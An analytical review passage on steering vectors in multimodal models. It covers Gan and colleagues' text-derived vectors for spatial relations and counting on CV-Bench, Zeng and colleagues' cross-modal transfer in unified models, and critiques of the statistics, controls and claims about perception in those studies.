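
Gan and colleagues covered four concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. For each concept, they collected 20 short sentences and marked the anchor word in each sentence that expresses the concept. In "The cat is on the table" the anchor is "on", and in "There are three apples in the basket" it is "three". With all three of their methods, they looked for a direction that distinguishes the anchor words.

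Mean shift is a difference in means between words. With $w_j$ for the $K$ anchor words and $S$ for the other words in the same sentences, the vector at layer $l$ is

$$m^{(l)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h^{(l)}(w_j) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h^{(l)}(t)$$

The second method trains a linear probe to tell anchor words from the others and uses the probe's direction as the steering vector. With only 20 sentences and thousands of dimensions, many different directions could separate the words. Gan and colleagues therefore compress the activations to ten dimensions with principal component analysis, train the probe there, and convert its direction $v$ back with $v' = Q^{\mathsf T} v$, where $Q$ is the compression matrix.

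The third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

A penalty during training keeps most of the weights $f_i(x)$ at zero, so each direction $d_i$ tends to represent one recognisable thing. Existing autoencoders have about 16,000 directions per layer for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama. Gan and colleagues found the directions most active on the anchor words, used OpenAI's o3-mini to discard the irrelevant ones, and averaged the rest. Fewer than ten directions per layer matched each concept.

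The spatial vector contrasts words like "on" and "under" with words like "cat" and "table". It encodes that a word expresses a spatial relation, and probably also that the word is a preposition. Because it doesn't favor left over right, it can help a model decide whether a cup is left of a bowl only by emphasizing spatial relations in general.

### Turning yellow-orange into red

Before trying to improve accuracy, Gan and colleagues tested whether a text vector affects image tokens. They gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange picture and added a "red" direction from Gemma's sparse autoencoder to the image tokens at layer 20. At a strength of about 25, the model still named the colour yellow-orange. At 50, the most likely answer was "orange", and beyond 75 it was "red". With other vectors, the answer for a green picture changed to teal and then blue, and the answer for a red one changed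 to purple and then blue.

So a direction found only in text can act on image tokens in an orderly way. In a post of the same title, they conclude that steering changes how the model sees and not just what it says, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. "Teal" lies between "green" and "blue" both as a word and as a colour, so the blending could happen while the model chooses a colour name. A better test of perception would be a question that requires the colour but not its name, such as which of two patches matches a third.

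The example also shows that steering can cause hallucination. The picture is yellow-orange, and the unsteered model identifies the colour correctly, but the steered model reports a colour that isn't there.

### Spatial relations and counting

For accuracy, Gan and colleagues used CV-Bench, a set of questions about images. They searched 16 middle layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 training questions, then tested the best setting on 150 others. They added the vectors to the text tokens of the input, its image tokens or both, but never to the answer. These are the accuracies with mean shift, which worked best overall:

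| Task and model | Unsteered | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Best of 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| Relations, PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Relations, Idefics3 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| Counting, PaliGemma2-3B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Counting, PaliGemma2-10B | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
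| Counting, Idefics3 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

The sparse autoencoder produced the largest counting gain of any method, 3.3 points on PaliGemma2-3B. Gan and colleagues report the same headline gains in the 2026 conference version.

With 150 questions, each question is worth 0.67 points. The largest gains in relations, 7.3 points, equal 11 questions, the gain on PaliGemma2-10B equals six, and the best counting gain equals five. Gan and colleagues don't report significance tests for CV-Bench, but these counts allow a rough check.

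A paired test compares the number of wrong answers steering corrected with the number of right answers it spoiled. A net gain of 11 passes the usual 5% threshold if steering spoiled no more than seven answers, which is plausible. A net gain of six passes only if it spoiled none. A net gain of five can't pass even then, since five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. This benchmark therefore gives fair evidence for two of the three gains in relations and almost none for counting.

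The best results overstate the gains a little, because each is the highest of nine scores for that model and task, from three methods and three choices of tokens. But mean shift raised relation scores on all three models, which is less likely to happen by chance.

The study includes no random-direction control. The same search over 96 combinations of layer and strength might also find a setting at which a random vector helps, for example by changing which answer letter the model tends to choose. This is worth checking because, on PaliGemma2-3B, the vector for attributes, built from words like "red" and "beautiful", also improved performance on spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that the vector helps the model identify the objects in question, but the result could equally mean that the vector's content matters less than they think.

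### Steering the question or steering the picture

For relations, most of the benefit comes from steering the text tokens. Across the three models, mean shift added 27 correct answers out of 450 when applied to text tokens alone, 8 when applied to image tokens alone, and 25 when applied to both. In their discussion, Gan and colleagues attribute the 83.3% on PaliGemma2-3B to steering both, but in their results that score comes from steering text tokens alone. For counting, steering image tokens worked slightly better than steering text tokens, adding 8 correct answers compared with 3.

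Token order matters for the claim that text steers vision. In Idefics3, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so when the picture comes before the question, as is usual, steering the question's tokens can't change the activations of the image tokens. Yet steering text tokens alone gave Idefics3 a gain of 10 questions, close to its best gain of 11. With the picture first, the vector must have changed how the model understood the question or what it looked for in the picture, but not how it represented the picture.

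PaliGemma2 is a less clear case because its image tokens and question tokens can attend to each other, so a change to the question could affect the image tokens in later layers. But the best setting for relations on PaliGemma2-3B was at layer 5, the earliest layer searched, where the question tokens are probably still close to the individual words. That setting also used the highest strength searched, so a better one may lie outside the range that Gan and colleagues tried.

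Better use of a picture helps the user wherever the improvement comes from, but only steering image tokens tests whether text directions improve the picture's representation. On CV-Bench, the evidence for this is a gain of 8 questions in 450 for relations and 8 for counting. In the colour example, steering had a strong effect on image tokens but did not improve accuracy.

### New data sets

Gan and colleagues then took the vectors, layers and strengths chosen on CV-Bench to five other tests. The two What'sUp sets ask how household objects are placed, BLINK asks which of two boxes fits an object better, and CLEVR and Super-CLEVR ask for counts in computer-generated scenes. The table gives accuracies without steering and with mean shift:

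| Test | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| What'sUp-B | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
| BLINK | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 |
| CLEVR | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 |

On average, mean shift added 7.6 points, the sparse autoencoder 6.0 and the probe 3.9, while the best prompt from CV-Bench added 1.0. The steering methods had one small advantage, because Gan and colleagues used 25 or 50 questions from each new test to choose whether to steer text tokens, image tokens or both.

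These samples are larger. On What'sUp-A and CLEVR, the two sets with the biggest improvements, the gains from mean shift were significant in a paired test in five of six cases. PaliGemma2-10B's gain on CLEVR appears as 9.8 points in one place and 12.0 in another, but either would be significant. Gan and colleagues report no such tests for the other three sets.

The pattern is hard to explain, however. Both PaliGemma2 models improved only on What'sUp-A and Idefics3 only on What'sUp-B, although the two are very similar. BLINK questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%. With about 97 questions, even the best score of 57.7% isn't clearly better than guessing.

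Idefics3's jump on CLEVR, from 59.8% to 94.0%, is stranger still. The same counting vector gave it only two more correct answers out of 150 on CV-Bench and two points on Super-CLEVR. Without steering, the model also did better on Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR, although Super-CLEVR is meant to be harder. Something specific seems to go wrong for this model on CLEVR, and all three kinds of vector fix most of it. Gan and colleagues guess that steering brings out a latent ability to count. Seeing a few of the model's wrong answers would help show whether it was miscounting at all. Excluding CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.5 points from mean shift and 0.6 from prompting.

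### Prompting as a baseline for seeing better

Gan and colleagues designed their prompting baseline more carefully than is usual in this literature. GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions of different lengths for each concept, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on the training questions. A typical instruction was to emphasise the positions of objects relative to each other. On the relations test, prompting changed the three scores by −2.0, −2.0 and +2.0 points. Each change amounts to only three questions, so prompting had no measurable effect.

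Gan and colleagues tested prompting too narrowly to conclude, as they do, that text prompts aren't enough to make these models understand images better. Every prompt included an instruction to reply with only a letter or a number, so the model couldn't describe the scene before answering. The PaliGemma2 models also require a fixed command, "answer en", before each question, and may not be good at following general advice. Prompting helped Idefics3 slightly more, with an average gain of two points over the five new data sets.

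For abstention, by contrast, a one-sentence instruction did far more than a vector. Most models can say "I can't tell" when asked, but telling a model to pay attention won't stop it from confusing left and right. Steering may therefore help more when a model lacks an ability than when it is unwilling to use one, although the unexplained results above make this conclusion tentative.

Gan and colleagues didn't compute the same vectors inside the vision-language models, but they name this as future work. We therefore can't tell from their results how much less effective a vector is when it comes from text.

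### Models that write and draw

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, measured that loss in a different kind of model, the unified multimodal model, which generates pictures as well as text. The three models in the study, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each use one set of weights to generate both text and image tokens, one after another. That allows a vector from either medium to steer the other.

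Zeng and colleagues chose eight concepts, each with two poles. Emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness and chaos are natural in both text and images, while size, depth (far or near), left-right position and colour (blue or red) are more visual. For each concept, they built 100 minimal pairs in text and 100 in images.

The text pairs differ only in the final word, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and the activation comes from that word. For the image pairs, a model generated a neutral picture, and an image editor changed it towards each of the two opposites, with instructions to change nothing else. The image activation is the average over all image tokens. For both text and images, the steering vector is the average difference between the two activations in a pair, scaled to length one.

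They added each vector at a block of neighbouring layers while the model wrote or drew. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then compared the steered output with the unsteered one and said which was, for example, happier. It could also call a tie, which counted as a failure. Repeating this over 20 prompts and a range of strengths gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) sums up how well the vector steers. Recovery compares a transferred vector with one computed in the medium that it steers:

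$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUC of the transferred vector}}{\text{AUC of the native vector}}$$

If the native vector for happy pictures has an AUC of 0.8 and the vector from happy sentences has an AUC of 0.6, recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The judge agreed reasonably well with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.62).

### What transfers and what doesn't

In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the native effect on text. The table gives the recovery for each concept there, along with the cosine between its text vector and its image vector:

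| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Depth | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Left-right | 0.07 | none given | −0.02 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The 84% average for images includes left-right, but the 74% average for text excludes it because the native text vector for that concept hardly worked, which would make the ratio meaningless. On the seven concepts with both figures, recovery was about 95% on images and 74% on text.

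The main comparison in this experiment has no random-direction control, but the left-right vector almost serves as one. It has the same length as the other vectors and was applied at the same strengths, yet the judge rarely saw an effect on images, so adding an arbitrary vector evidently isn't enough. The steering also had to work towards both poles, and damaging the picture couldn't do that.

Steering left-right relations may fail because of how the vector is computed and applied. Averaging over all image tokens discards most of the information about where things are. Adding the same vector to every token can make the whole picture redder, but it doesn't distinguish the tokens that should contain the object from those that shouldn't. This also resolves an apparent conflict with Gan and colleagues, whose largest gains on CV-Bench were for spatial relations. Their vector only had to draw attention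 to relations, not change left into right.

Size vectors from text worked well on images, with an average recovery of 112% over all models and layers, but those from images worked poorly on text, at 32%. An edited picture of a giant traffic cone differs from a picture of a tiny one mainly in how many tokens show the cone. The average over tokens may reflect this difference as more cone and less car park, and there's no reason why that should make a model write "large". This explanation is a guess, and it can't be complete, because the depth pairs also change how much of the frame the subject fills, yet their vectors transferred to text much better.

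In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than native image vectors did, with average recoveries of 110% and 120%. Zeng and colleagues reasonably attribute this to weak native vectors, whose AUC in the middle layers was only 0.44 and 0.43, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Recovery is measured relative to the native vector's performance, so a weak native vector raises it.

Recovery doesn't account for differences in steering strength. Zeng and colleagues tested each vector over the range of strengths that the model could tolerate before its output broke down. On images, that range was 1.5 times wider for text vectors than for native ones in UniAR, three times wider in Liquid and more than three times wider in Emu3.5. A recovery of 100% therefore means that the text vector can steer as well as the native one, but it may need to be applied more strongly.

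They also tried concepts that belong to only one medium. A vector for formal language, computed from pairs like "I gotta go" and "I need to go", put people in generated images in suits and dress shoes. A vector computed from sharp and pixelated versions of the same pictures made UniAR's text short and vague, with lines like "I'm not sure what I'm doing". In the published example, its answers fell from about 65 words to 36, compared with 57 to 73 for other directions, including random ones. The directions evidently carry associations far beyond the contrast that produced them, so a vector described as "the" direction for hallucination or refusal may also affect other behavior.

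### An asymmetry, larger or smaller

Wang and Li (2026) got a more negative result in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*. According to Zeng and colleagues, text vectors transferred well to image generation, but image vectors did not steer text well.

Three differences between the studies could explain this. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which has separate weights and training objectives for language and image generation. They built both kinds of vector from minimal text inputs, without pairs of edited pictures. They also measured the effect on short answers to closed questions, whereas Zeng and colleagues let the model write freely.

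Some independent evidence supports the importance of architecture. Kang et al. (2026) trained models to either understand or generate images and tested whether the skill carried over to the other task. It did so consistently in models with a fully shared backbone and a single visual encoder, but little or not at all in loosely connected designs. Steering may behave differently from training, however. Architecture also can't fully explain transfer, because Wang and Li also found limited transfer from images to text in models that generate everything token by token.

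Whether a vector appears to transfer probably also depends on how transfer is measured. Zeng and colleagues computed a vector for camera height from images, applied it to UniAR, and asked the model to complete a sentence about where a shot was taken from. The probability of "below" rose from 3.7% to 12.8%, but "below" never became the most likely next word. When they asked directly whether the shot was from above or below, the model answered "above" at every steering strength. With only the closed question, they would have found no transfer, though the same small shift might show in a free description.

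The two papers also disagree less than their headline claims suggest, since both found that text vectors steer images more easily than image vectors steer text. Averaged over all models, layers and concepts, Zeng and colleagues measured a recovery of 104% from text to images and 68% from images to text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors recovered only 37% to 59% of the native effect on text in the early and middle layers, but 87% and 91% in late layers. The papers differ on how weak the effect of image vectors on text is, which seems to depend on the model and the layer.

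### How directions can agree across separate regions

In UniAR's middle layers, pictures and sentences occupy separate regions of the activation space, largely regardless of what the pictures show. The average happy picture is 53 times further from the average happy sentence than from the average sad picture, and for the other concepts the ratio is between 7 and 40. Transfer works even though a picture and a sentence about the same concept have very different activations.

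A steering vector is a difference, though, and subtraction cancels whatever all pictures share. Suppose the first coordinate mostly records the medium and the second records mood:

| | Sad | Happy | Happy minus sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | (0,0) | (0,2) | (0,2) |
| Picture | (10,0) | (12,2) | (2,2) |

The happy picture is 12 away from the happy sentence and 2.8 from the sad picture, yet the text and image difference vectors have a cosine of 0.71. Adding the text vector to the sad picture gives (10,2), which has the happy picture's mood and still lies among the pictures.

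The measured cosines are lower than in this example. For emotion in UniAR, the cosine between the text and image vectors is 0.47, so about 22% of the text vector's squared length lies along the image vector. The audit found an overlap of the same order between text refusal directions and image-induced shifts. This partial overlap might explain why text vectors have to be applied more strongly to images, since only part of the steering lies along the image vector's direction.

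Adding a large orthogonal component to a steering vector seems to do surprisingly little harm. Zeng and colleagues mixed a text vector equally with a random direction, and its AUC on text fell only from 0.56 to 0.50. Mixing the text vector with the image vector gave no clear gain over the text vector alone, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.58 depending on the proportions.

But agreement between directions doesn't fully explain how well the vectors transfer. In UniAR, the two depth vectors are almost perpendicular, yet they recovered 85% and 96% of the native effect. The colour vectors agree best, but the one from images recovered only 47% on text. Across all models and layers, and all concepts except left-right, the correlation between cosine similarity and recovery was a modest 0.38. For text vectors applied to images, it was 0.76 in UniAR and slightly negative in the other two models.

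A likely reason is that a model can have more than one direction for a concept, as later studies of refusal found. Because UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid apply the same weights to word tokens and image tokens, a layer that has learned to respond to "nearby" in a sentence may respond to the same direction in an image token, even if images normally represent nearness along a different direction. Nobody has traced this mechanism in these models, but it would also explain why comparing two vectors is a poor substitute for testing them.

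### Drawing a picture and reading one

None of the transfer results in unified models show that a text vector helps a model interpret images. When Zeng and colleagues steered text, they gave the model no image and prompted it to write from imagination. When they steered images, they added the vector to the tokens the model was generating, where it directly affects which piece of the image comes next. But when a model answers a question about an image, the image tokens are input, and changing them has an effect only if the model draws on what changed when it generates the answer.

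*The Narrow Gate* reports that models trained from the start to generate both text and images tend to pass visual information to text through a single token after the image. Models adapted from a language model, like those in the rest of this literature, spread that information over many image tokens. Adding a vector to all the image tokens could therefore work well in one design and do little in the other.

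Image generation and questions about images also have different standards of success. Any happier face counts as success when a model is asked to draw a person, because the request has no correct mood. A vector that makes the model find happiness or redness everywhere would pass that test, but it would cause hallucinations when the model is asked about a photograph, where the question has a correct answer. The yellow-orange picture that became red is an example.

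In a convincing test with pictures as input, steering has to change the answer in a way that depends on the picture. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* comes closest to this. It takes the activations of an object's image tokens when the prompt asks about that object, and subtracts the activations of the same tokens when the prompt asks about something else. The prompt comes before the picture, so it can influence the image tokens.

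The vector appears to mark an object as relevant to the question. Adding the vector to the tokens of a blue cross made Qwen2.5-VL-7B count two green shapes in a picture that had only one. Such interventions changed about 60% of correct answers to counting questions and nearly all correct answers to the other questions. Vectors from simple coloured shapes also worked on photographs.

This approach can also change the model's answers about position. Asked what is to the left of a bottle, the model named a different object after the researchers added the vector to that object's tokens and subtracted it from the correct object's tokens. A vector added to the whole image can't target individual objects this way. However, all of these successes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the vectors came from image tokens. No one has yet tested whether a vector computed from text alone could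 target an object in the same way and correct a mistake.
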